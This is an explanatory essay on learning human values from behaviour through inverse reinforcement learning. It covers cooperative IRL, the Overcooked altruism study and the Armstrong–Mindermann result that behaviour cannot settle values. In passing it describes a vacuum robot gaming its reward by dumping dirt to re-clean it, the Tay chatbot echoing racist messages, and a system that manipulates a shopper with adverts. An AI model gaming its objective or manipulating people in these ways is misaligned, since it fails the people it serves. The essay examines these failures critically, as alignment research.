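# Learning implicit human values from observed behaviour

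## The idea of learning values by watching people

Value learning is the problem of building an AI system that finds out what people care about and then acts accordingly. In one family of proposals, the system would watch what people do, work out what they must care about for their behaviour to make sense, and use the answer to serve them.

The proposals respond to a practical problem: designers normally give a machine a written objective, and people write objectives badly. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, retell a textbook case in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the job of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. The owner wants a clean floor, but if the robot can also empty its container, its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. That mistake is easy to fix once somebody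 has seen it, but nobody can prove in advance that an objective is the right one, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against. Designers also write objectives with only a few situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that an objective that produces good behaviour in those situations may produce bad behaviour on a type of terrain the designer never considered.

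The list of things that matter is much longer for a household or a city than for a carpet. Nobody has written it out, and probably nobody could, yet people act on it all day. For example, they lower their voices in hospitals and let the shopper with one item go first. People's behaviour seems to contain the information that their instructions leave out, which is the main attraction of learning from it.

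### Terms

Conversational distance, the gap two people leave between them when they talk, is a good example because almost everyone manages it well without being able to say how.

A value is what a person or group treats as worth having, doing or protecting. Privacy and warmth are both values that affect how close people stand when they talk, with privacy favouring more distance and warmth favouring less. A preference is narrower and ranks options, such as standing at arm's length over standing at half that distance. A norm is a shared standard of conduct that other people uphold by approving and disapproving, as when a stranger steps back from someone who has leaned in too close. The norm for conversational distance is an implicit norm, which people follow and enforce but cannot state as a single rule, because the right distance depends on the noise in the room, how well the two people know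 each other, whether one is the other's boss, and many other things. An explicit norm is one that somebody has stated in words, such as the rule on a pharmacy sign that customers should wait behind the line.

Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in each situation. For example, this woman stands half a metre from her sister, a metre from a new client, and closer to both in a loud bar. A reward function gives each situation or act a number for how good it is to the agent, say plus one for standing a metre from the client and minus five for standing a hand's breadth away. The policy only describes her conduct, while the reward function offers an explanation that can extend to cases nobody has observed yet, such as the same woman and client in a crowded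 lift.

### The comparison with a child

Children appear to absorb the values of the surrounding culture by watching and interacting with people. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) argue from this comparison that an AI system might learn a community's values the same way, so each community could have a system attuned to it instead of one universal code. They tried the idea on data from adults playing a cooking game. Andrew Meltzoff, a developmental psychologist on the team, told the University of Washington (2025) that the values children learn are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". The team took its inspiration from earlier research at the university, which found that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than children from other backgrounds.

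The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has suggested how people might pick up values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) summarises his example from Orissa, India, where temples have zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. On Haidt's account, a child who spends years moving through such spaces will later find abstract ideas of sacredness and asceticism natural, even self-evident.

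But that child also walks through the temple herself, and somebody probably catches her arm when she heads for the wrong door. Adults often correct children and give them reasons, good and bad. She learns from a correction that a particular act was wrong, and from a reason what made it wrong. Someone who only watches gets neither, unless they happen to see another person being corrected. Rajesh Rao, the senior author of the cooking-game study, has planned for more than watching. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes his project on "raising" AI agents in different cultures as one with deep human feedback throughout the learning.

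Children also dislike pain and being left out before anyone teaches them to, and they can guess from their own experience why other people avoid these things. A machine has no such experience to draw on. Children can also learn bad values by watching. Oliveira and colleagues note that children acquire implicit racial biases from observing adults, and they accept that an AI system could pick up a community's prejudices in the same way. The comparison with children makes it plausible that a machine could learn much of what a community values by observation, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that observation would be enough.

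### From skills to values

The technical version of the idea predates the concern with ethics. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of recovering an agent's goals from its behaviour in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) presented methods for solving it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for the behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems are optimising. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

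That ambiguity turned out to be tolerable for learning skills. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The method is therefore useful for building a machine that drives well, but much less useful for learning what the driver cares about, because it can reproduce the behaviour without identifying the values behind it.

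The ambition to build AI that learns values by watching people grew around 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drew up research priorities with input from a conference that year, and their document became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) quotes a passage from the document that gives two ways to align AI with human values: a system could infer the preferences of a rational or nearly rational actor from behaviour, or designers could draw on the way humans acquire ethical values.

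Russell and his colleagues soon found two flaws in learning values only by watching people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that observes people in the morning and correctly infers that they want coffee. If the robot adopts the human reward function as its own, it will want coffee too. This is easily fixed by making the robot's objective to get the human what the human wants. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person is simply doing the task efficiently, and an efficient performance makes a poor lesson. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee never shows the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left too long on the hotplate.

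Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative, a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning. They proved that behaving as an expert would when acting alone is generally not the human's best strategy. In a navigation example, a robot that watched an expert's route learned where the highest reward was and little else. When the human took a less efficient route past several good spots, the robot estimated the rewards across the whole map more accurately. The best strategies in such games were very hard to compute, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor.

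The game assumes that the human sees the true reward function at the start. People who cannot put their values into words may still know them in this sense, provided that what they choose and teach follows from those values. The model does not fit someone whose choices come from a motive they would disown.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should begin uncertain what these are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. He used "preferences" very broadly, to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future.

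### What exactly is there to recover?

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, a practice known as revealed preference. If a shopper can afford either tea or coffee and takes the tea, they conclude that she prefers tea. Sotala acknowledges the strength of this approach. It treats preference as a black box, a function that takes in the state of the person and of the world and outputs a decision, and economists can build useful models on it without knowing anyone's reasons.

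Sotala complained in 2016 that no proposal for value learning had satisfactorily defined human values, and that preference in the economists' sense could not fill the gap. People's choices are well known to violate the axioms of utility theory, the standard mathematics of consistent preference, but Sotala thinks this is the lesser problem. He cites a test for small children called "Less Is More", in which the child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two and receives the treats from the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule, so judging by their choices, they prefer fewer treats. The researchers did not report how the children reacted, but Sotala reasonably presumes that they were not happy.

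In a harder case, an adult addicted to a drug can want it and also want not to want it. Sotala cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting and liking have distinct neural processes, so an intervention can suppress either one without affecting the other. A person's choices may therefore reflect a craving for something they no longer enjoy.

Sotala's own definition borrows from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect to reach from it. He suggests that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the concept and those situations become valued for their own sake. The brain may store this value at least partly as affect, the good or bad feeling that a concept carries. This feeling changes with context, as the appeal of food changes with hunger. A value learner would then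 map what a person finds rewarding, work out which concepts carry which feelings, and use that map to rank outcomes.

This definition gives the learner some structure to generalise from, which a bare list of choices does not. Sotala acknowledges that it is unfinished. It is too vague to yield new predictions, and its focus on liking over wanting rests on an intuition. It also doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, although the addict was one of his main examples against revealed preference.

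Some of the confusion comes from not distinguishing between what people do, what they want and what they think is right. A father might ban phones at dinner but check his own under the table every few minutes. He wants to know whether his boss has replied, and probably also wants a pleasant meal with his family. He thinks the ban is right. A system that copies him learns his policy, including the glances at his phone. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is designed to infer what he wants. Neither method is designed to learn what he thinks is right, which is often what people mean when they talk about giving machines human values.

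Kim and colleagues make a related argument that "values" can mean either what people find preferable or ethical principles that one could reasonably defend, and that people come to know the two in different ways. The fact that many people behave in some way does not show that anyone ought to. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it replied in kind. Their standard for ethical principles is stricter than what people think is right, because a person can sincerely hold a principle that nobody could reasonably defend.

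### Two difficulties

There may be two obstacles to learning people's values from their behaviour. Each rests on an empirical claim about people that could turn out to be false.

The first problem is that many of the choices a learner would observe come from instincts that the person cannot state and would reject if somebody else stated them. The problem lies in the rejection, since people's inability to state their instincts was the reason for watching them in the first place. For instance, a manager might favour one of two equal applicants because of the applicant's name and be appalled to find this out. Her decisions would look like evidence that she values such names. Kim and colleagues point to research on "bounded ethicality", in which often unconscious influences lead people to act against their own moral beliefs, for example by discriminating in hiring. The claim would fail if people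 who learned the real causes of their choices mostly stood by them. In some areas they probably would. For example, a man who discovers that he keeps a metre from strangers out of inherited wariness will most likely go on keeping it.

The second claim is that people judge many acts only once somebody has done them. On a weak reading, people already hold a verdict but voice it only after the act. Their earlier conduct may still reflect that verdict, because they will have avoided the act themselves, and a patient observer could infer it. On the strong reading, people form no verdict until the act occurs, so their earlier behaviour cannot reveal one. The strong reading would be false if an observer who knew a community's past conduct and stated norms could predict its reactions to new kinds of act about as well as someone who had seen the first reactions.

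A legal case that Sotala discusses shows how hard the two readings are to tell apart. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, with no upper limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Justice Douglas wrote that the idea of a trespass suit for every transcontinental flight offended common sense, though people had not found the rule objectionable in this way before there were flights. But Sotala's explanation is that the change did landowners little harm and opened up a new way to travel. If so, a learner that had learned why people cared about owning land might have predicted the ruling before the first flight, while one that had learned only their preference for ownership without an upper limit could not have.

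## How a value is inferred from choices

Before inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can infer a reward function from behaviour, the designer has to decide what to record, how to describe it, and what to assume about how people's wants lead to their actions.

### From a record to a reward

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes one of the first large tests of IRL, which aimed to learn what taxi drivers in Pittsburgh care about when they choose a route. The researchers collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and split it into about 13,000 trips. IRL uses a list of situations and the act the person chose in each one. Here the situation was the driver's current stretch of road and destination, and the act was the road taken at the next junction. The GPS data did not include passengers' requests,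 so a detour to a cash machine for a passenger would look like the driver's own preference.

The road network had more than 300,000 stretches of road, far too many to learn a separate reward for each one. Designers get around this by describing every situation with a few features, which are measurable properties that might matter to the person. The method then learns a weight for each feature. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, covering the type of road, its speed, the number of lanes and the kinds of turn. The reward for a route is a weighted sum, along these lines:

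reward of route = w₁ × (miles of interstate) + w₂ × (miles of local road) + w₃ × (number of hard left turns) + …

A feature that the designer leaves out cannot receive a weight, but it can still distort the other weights. For example, if a driver avoids a narrow street because his ex-wife lives there, and the model has no feature for where she lives, his choice will look like a dislike of narrow streets.

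Motives can also be misidentified when the model of a person's choices leaves one out. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) studied how people infer from someone's choices how much that person cares about others. One player repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing payoffs with a second player, who tried to predict the choices. The researchers compared 526 formulas for the chooser's reward, because a formula can only separate the motives it has terms for. If a formula has no term for caring about the other player, for example, that care appears as a dislike of inequality, and the estimates may be stable even though they misdescribe the person.

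The designer also needs a planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. A perfect planner would take the best option every time, which no real taxi driver does. Many methods therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but make random errors. The probability of an act is proportional to exp(β × its reward), so for a single choice:

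P(act) = exp(β × reward of the act) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all available acts

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The exponential keeps every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Some researchers, including Stanley and colleagues, use a "temperature", equal to 1/β, instead.

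Most acts also have later consequences. Designers can score each act by the total reward of its best continuation, or they can apply the formula to whole routes, as Ziebart and colleagues did. Suppose a driver can take one road straight to the destination or another that later forks into two, and all three routes are equally good. The formula gives each route a probability of one third when applied to whole routes. When applied turn by turn, it gives the direct road one half and the other two routes a quarter each. If drivers used all three equally often, an analyst working turn by turn would conclude that they disliked the direct road.

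The last step is to search for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose a woman eats crisps on 80 of 100 evenings and fruit on the other 20. With β = 1, the odds of crisps over fruit are exp(reward of crisps − reward of fruit). The observed odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so the reward of crisps must be ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than the reward of fruit.

With dozens of features this shortcut no longer works, and a computer has to find the answer by repeated adjustment. For the snacks, it might start with equal rewards, which predict 50 evenings of crisps. The record shows 80, so the computer raises the reward for crisps. Making it 1 higher than the other reward predicts 73 evenings, which is too few, and making it 2 higher predicts 88, which is too many. A difference of 1.39 matches the record and makes it about 230 million times as probable as equal rewards would.

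The figure of 1.39 is meaningful only as the gap between the two snacks' rewards, since adding 10 to both would not change the predicted choices. The gap also depends on β. The same record gives 0.69 with β = 2 and 2.77 with β = 0.5. For one person this is only a change of units, but it matters when comparing two people. If a second woman has the same record and the designer gives her a β of 2, she will appear to care half as much about the difference but choose more carefully. We cannot tell from her choices whether this is true or whether she is just like the first woman. In the standard method that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses as a baseline, the designer fixes β for each person in advance and fits only the rewards.

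The formula also treats the 20 evenings of fruit as noise. She may like some variety, but the formula can't account for that because yesterday's snack is not among the features. A machine that always buys the snack with the higher reward would buy crisps every time. The value 1.39 measures how strongly her choices favour crisps, which may differ from how much she would say she values them.

For the taxi drivers, the computer compared predictions with records in the same way, but for all 22 features at once. It adjusted the weights until the predicted routes contained, on average, as many miles of each kind of road and as many turns of each kind as the real ones. Many different patterns of driving would produce those averages. The "maximum entropy" of the title is the rule of choosing the pattern that shows no preference beyond what the averages require, and the exponential formula describes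 that pattern.

Ziebart and colleagues then tested the weights on 7,403 trips that they had kept out of the training data. Given only the start and the destination, their model predicted routes that overlapped with the real ones for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. This modest gain comes from what the drivers cared about besides speed. The weights applied to the new trips because those trips had the same features. In the snack example, a record that only distinguishes "crisps" from "fruit" gives no prediction for salted nuts. If the designer had described snacks by how salty they are, a high reward for salt would also apply to the nuts, whether or not the person likes them.

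### The cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues applied this procedure to altruism, which they define as acting to benefit others at a cost to oneself. They recruited 300 adults in the United States through online platforms, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which a chef puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup to cook and delivers it for 10 points. Each round lasted 60 seconds.

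A second chef worked in an adjoining kitchen, much farther from the onions. The participants didn't know that this player was a bot. Whenever it walked past the counter between the kitchens with empty hands, it called for help, and the participant could put an onion on the counter for it. Helping took time, so the participant could make less soup.

In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup delivered and Latino participants shared 0.24. The difference is statistically significant, but it is less than half the standard deviation in either group (0.21 and 0.28), so many White participants shared more than many Latino participants.

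The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group. Men shared more than women, by a margin about twice as large as the one between the cultural groups, although the Latino participants still shared significantly more than the White participants. Some of the gap that the AI later learned may therefore come from gender.

In the second round, everyone moved to the worse kitchen, where half of them met a bot that gave them onions and half met one that never did. Everyone returned to the better kitchen for the third round. Those who had received help shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others hardly changed. The difference between the cultural groups was significant only in the first round. In this game, brief help from a bot thus had a larger effect on sharing than cultural background did.

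The researchers trained the AI only on first-round data. They cut the data into 2,958 short traces, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it down. In 476 of these, the onion went to the other player. They trained one agent on the White participants' traces and one on the Latino participants'. For comparison, they trained two more agents on the extremes, one only on sharing and the other only on cooking.

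*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) calculates rewards with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, so one feature can count for more or less depending on the others. The network starts with arbitrary rewards. A reinforcement learning program finds a policy that does well by those rewards, and the computer compares how often the policy and the observed people end up in each situation. It then adjusts the network to shrink the difference and repeats the process.

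Wulfmeier and colleagues could check the rewards they learned because their demonstrations came from a simulated agent whose true reward function they knew. Nobody knows the true reward function of the 300 players, so Oliveira and colleagues had to check how closely the trained policy's movements resembled the players', which tests the values only indirectly.

The learned rewards differed in the expected direction. Both agents placed a high value on onions in their own pot, which is the point of the game. If that value is set to 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.08 to the agent trained on White participants and 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino participants. These weights don't measure generosity directly. The Latino participants shared about 1.7 times as many onions per soup as the White participants, but their agent's weight was more than three times as high.

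Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary supervised learning, which imitates examples, could have copied each group's average behaviour without IRL. They claim that a reward function has the advantage of applying to situations the agent has never seen. Much of their case therefore depends on two further tests.

In one test, the researchers rearranged the kitchen in six ways. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one. They compared the average reward each agent would get from sharing an onion with the reward it would get from cooking it. Without further training, the "Latino" agent scored sharing higher relative to cooking than the "White" agent did in all six layouts. The learned difference therefore persisted when the layout changed. The test does not show whether the participants would have behaved that way,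 because they had played only in the original kitchen.

The other test replaced onions with money. The AI agent started with 5 units and a poorer agent with 2. Both had expenses of 1 or 2 units at every step, but the AI agent received much larger pay. At each of 100 steps, it could keep its money or donate 1 unit. The "Latino" agent donated more often than the "White" agent, and both tended to donate when they had plenty and the poorer agent had run out. The "Latino" agent still donated more often when the researchers changed the length of the game and the odds of a large expense.

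### Did the agents learn a value implicitly?

The study's title describes the learning of altruistic values as "implicit", which is accurate in one sense. An algorithm estimated the figure of 0.27 from where people put onions. No participant stated a value or rated an act as right or wrong, and no programmer entered the figure. This is a small but real achievement for a system that is supposed to learn from conduct.

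The researchers described the game with nine features, which the network received as 18 numbers. They chose and adjusted the features based on rules of thumb and how well training went. Most of the features concerned the agent's own position and direction, but one recorded whether the other player had an onion, which comes close to a description of altruism in this game. The researchers supplied that idea, and the algorithm learned how much weight to give it.

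The features also limit which motive the algorithm could find. None of them records whether the bot was calling for help, how far it had to walk, or the score. A participant might have shared because somebody asked, because the kitchens were unfair, or because she was already well ahead, and all three motives would have ended up in the same few weights. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards may capture fairness as well as altruism, but these features cannot distinguish the two. Stanley and colleagues found the same ambiguity in much simpler choices, where a single division of payoffs can come from generosity, guilt or indifference.

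The donation task is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers, not the agent, linked onions to money. They turned "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource". The second substitution is debatable because the original list also contained "agent has onion", which seems closer to having a resource, since the player has already used the onions in the pot for soup. The researchers may have preferred the pot because it leads to points. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

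The two agents then had identical instructions except for the weight given to the other agent having money, which was 0.27 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so it would have been surprising if the first had donated less. The result shows that a learned weight can guide choices in a new task once someone has specified which parts of the old task correspond to which parts of the new one. Recognising that correspondence is the hard part, and the paper calls learning features that generalise an important direction for future research.

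The participants were not given the donation task either. Oliveira and colleagues say that this would be worth doing, and that an agent that failed to predict their choices would be culturally misaligned. They cite a study that gives good reason to worry about this, in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If framing can change how the same people treat each other in the same game, a weight learned from one minute of making soup may not predict how they would treat someone who has run out of money.

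The study also never asked participants whether they endorsed the values the algorithm attributed to them. It measured only behaviour, which the researchers list as a limitation. If a White participant were told that, according to the model, she values a stranger's having something 8% as much as her own success, she might accept it. Or she might reply that the instructions were to make as much soup as possible and that she gives to charity every month. Her pay did not depend on her score, so she had little at stake, and it is hard to know how strongly her choices indicate what she cares about.

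The researchers have become more careful about some of this. The subtitle of *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, refers to implicit learning of "human value systems". The published version narrows this to altruistic cultural values and describes the result as a proof of concept. Rao still told the University of Washington that he expects the approach to scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture. Such data would help with the framing problem because the agent would see the same people in many settings, but it would not show which of the regularities the agent found were ones that people endorsed.

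### Starting from named values

One approach is to tell the system which values to look for. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method starts with a list of values that matter in a domain and learns two things. A value's *grounding* is what it means in practice, expressed as a score for how well each act serves it. An agent's *value system* is the weight it gives each value. The agent's reward for an act is the sum of the act's scores, each multiplied by the weight of its value.

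Suppose the values for a journey to work are speed and safety. The motorway scores 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on safety, while the back road scores 0.4 and 0.8. A commuter who gives speed a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 gets a total of 0.69 from the motorway and 0.52 from the back road, so she should prefer the motorway. Her neighbour has the opposite weights, gets 0.41 and 0.68, and should prefer the back road. They agree about which road is safer and disagree only about how much safety matters, which a single learned number for each road would not show.

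This is a clear improvement on a network whose weights people have to interpret afterwards, but it makes strong assumptions. People have to supply the list of values, so the method cannot discover one that they forgot. Because it uses a weighted sum, enough speed can always make up for a loss of safety, which doesn't suit someone who would never accept certain risks. The method also assumes that people act mainly on their values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention Haidt's view that ethical judgements come mostly from fast, automatic intuitions, but they argue that building such systems requires values in a form that a computer can work with, even if that means some simplification.

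*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, extends the approach to whole populations. It sorts agents into clusters with similar weights and learns a policy for each cluster. The algorithm learns from comparisons in which each agent reports which of two courses of action it prefers overall and which better serves each value, rather than relying on observed behaviour. The group considers it risky to learn from behaviour alone, because the resulting rewards may only separate the best behaviour from everything else. For example, a woman who always takes her ideal route to work never reveals which of two bad routes she would mind less, which a machine would need to know if her usual road were closed.

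This method assumes that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. The researchers offer medicine as a field where this assumption holds. It seems less likely to hold for a value such as fairness, since people who say they favour it may mean either equal shares or shares according to effort. The method also requires all weights to be positive, so it cannot represent someone who prefers others to do badly. Stanley and colleagues found that such antisocial preferences are more common than earlier estimates suggested.

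So far the group has tested these methods only in simulations, including one of firefighters and one of drivers on a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The researchers built the simulated agents to act on values, so success shows that an algorithm can recover values from behaviour they produced, but not how much of human behaviour is produced by values.

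## Why a record of behaviour fits many different values

In the snack example, a woman ate crisps on 80 of 100 evenings and fruit on the other 20, and the calculation put her reward for crisps 1.39 higher than for fruit. The calculation assumes that she picks the better option more often than the worse one. Suppose instead that she would like to eat fruit every evening but gives in to the crisps four times out of five. Her record would be the same, but a machine built to help her should buy fruit rather than crisps.

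Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching a person for longer cannot settle whether an action reflects her values or an error. To decide, an observer needs a premise about what counts as a value and what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann call this premise a normative assumption, and it cannot be inferred from any amount of behaviour.

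### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer in their model already knows π and the environment perfectly, so more observation would add nothing. The observer still has to infer which pair (p, R) produced π, and any pair with p(R) = π fits the behaviour perfectly.

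For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function it receives and always output π. An observer who knows only the policy therefore can't tell which reward function the agent has, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't tell what either number is.

Three extreme pairs, which the paper calls degenerate, show how bad the wrong answers can be. The theorem's policies fix one act for each situation, so we can treat each of the woman's 100 evenings as a separate situation.

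The indifferent planner is paired with a reward of zero for everything. On this account she cares about nothing and would have eaten the same snacks on the same evenings whatever she wanted. A machine that adopted this reward function would have no reason to buy her any particular snack, or any food at all.

The greedy planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. It fits her record if the reward is 1 for whatever she did and 0 for anything else. Under this reading, she wanted crisps on exactly the 80 evenings when she ate them, wanted fruit on the other 20, and has never made a mistake. A machine built to satisfy these wants would reproduce all her habits, including any she is trying to break.

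The anti-greedy planner always takes the act with the lowest reward. It fits her record if the reward is −1 for whatever she did and 0 for anything else. On this reading, she disliked every snack on the evening she ate it and chose the worse one 100 times in a row. A machine that used this reading to help her would buy fruit on the 80 evenings she chose crisps and crisps on the 20 evenings she chose fruit.

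We can reverse the ordinary explanation in the same way. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, a reward gap of 1.39 in favour of crisps gives odds of exp(1.39), or 4 to 1, that she picks crisps. If β is −1, she picks the worse option more often, so a gap of 1.39 in favour of fruit gives the same odds of picking crisps, exp(−1 × −1.39).

Nobody would believe this about a real person, but nothing in the record counts against it. In some cases the reversed explanation is even plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that he probably doesn't hold those two. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win big, and have judged from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead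 her to call.

### What the machine stands to lose

Regret, the usual measure of the damage, is the gap between the reward a machine could have obtained for a person and the reward it did obtain. Suppose a machine buys someone either crisps or fruit each evening, and the reward for each snack lies between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when the machine buys a snack worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it buys crisps with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 − q) if the person loves crisps and hates fruit, and 2q if the reverse is true. Tossing a coin is the safest choice, because the expected regret is then 1 in both cases, half of the maximum.

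Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from earlier work on machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret. Observing the person cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with her behaviour. This is a worst-case bound, so a machine might do much better in practice, but its record of her behaviour could not guarantee that.

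### Why simpler explanations do not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this preference does not answer the theorem, even though it seems simpler to suppose that a woman likes crisps than that she picked the worst snack 100 times running.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If a planner and a reward function fit her behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy, so a program for the pair needs only one more instruction to output the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a program for the policy needs only a few more lines to output the reward function "reward 1 for whatever she does" and a planner that picks the highest reward. The degenerate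 pairs are thus about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

A believable explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would need the size of that effect for each product. It would also have to settle questions people disagree about. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. An explanation that includes all this contains information that is not in the policy.

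This part of the argument is only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the believable explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they don't precisely define "reasonable". They conjecture that the believable explanation is more complex, but they could hardly prove it, because a formal definition of "believable" would come close to solving the whole problem.

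The argument from reversal is stronger because it does not depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of a program. Even if simplicity ruled out the degenerate pairs, it would still not favour the woman who likes crisps over the perverse woman who likes fruit.

### Why more observation does not help

Much of the ordinary ambiguity in IRL is harmless, such as whether to add 10 to the rewards of both snacks. Other ambiguities disappear when the observer sees the person in new surroundings. A commuter who always takes the motorway may like speed or dislike traffic lights, and a week of temporary lights on the motorway would help show which. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if actions have sufficiently different consequences across environments, a learned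 reward function will work in new environments even when the observer has not fully identified it.

Such results apply when the planner is known. When it is unknown, observing behaviour in new surroundings doesn't help, because the policy in the theorem already covers every situation. If the woman eats fruit at a party, we can add to the greedy explanation that she wants fruit at parties, or to the anti-greedy explanation that she dislikes it, and both still fit her behaviour.

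Suppose a system shows a shopper manipulative adverts and she buys more crisps. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the system may naively conclude that she really likes crisps. She may be a rational shopper who wants crisps after seeing an advert, or her wants may be unchanged and the advert may be overriding them. Both explanations fit every purchase she will ever make, with or without the adverts.

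A person's beliefs are also unknown. The woman might be eating crisps because she thinks they are good for her. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, and finds that behaviour only partly identifies that model too.

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They don't conclude that value learning is hopeless, because the theorem only rules out learning values from behaviour without normative assumptions. Even quite weak assumptions rule out some planners. Assuming that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want rules out the anti-greedy planner, and assuming that their wants affect what they do rules out the indifferent one. Neither assumption helps with the harder question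 of whether the crisps are a preference or a weakness.

### Modelling particular biases

One way to answer that question is to build known human biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value steeply over the first days of waiting and more gently after that. Their model divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1, $110 in 31 days counts as 3.44 and $100 in 30 days counts as 3.23, so the person prefers to wait the extra day. Once the 30 days have passed, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the person takes the $100.

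The researchers applied the model to someone choosing where to eat on a small map. In two of three episodes, the person ends up at a doughnut shop. In the other, they reach a vegetarian café by a longer route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model without the bias infers that they prefer doughnuts and has to treat the detour as a random error. Evans and colleagues' model can explain the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation, and it gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also judged that the person prefers the café.

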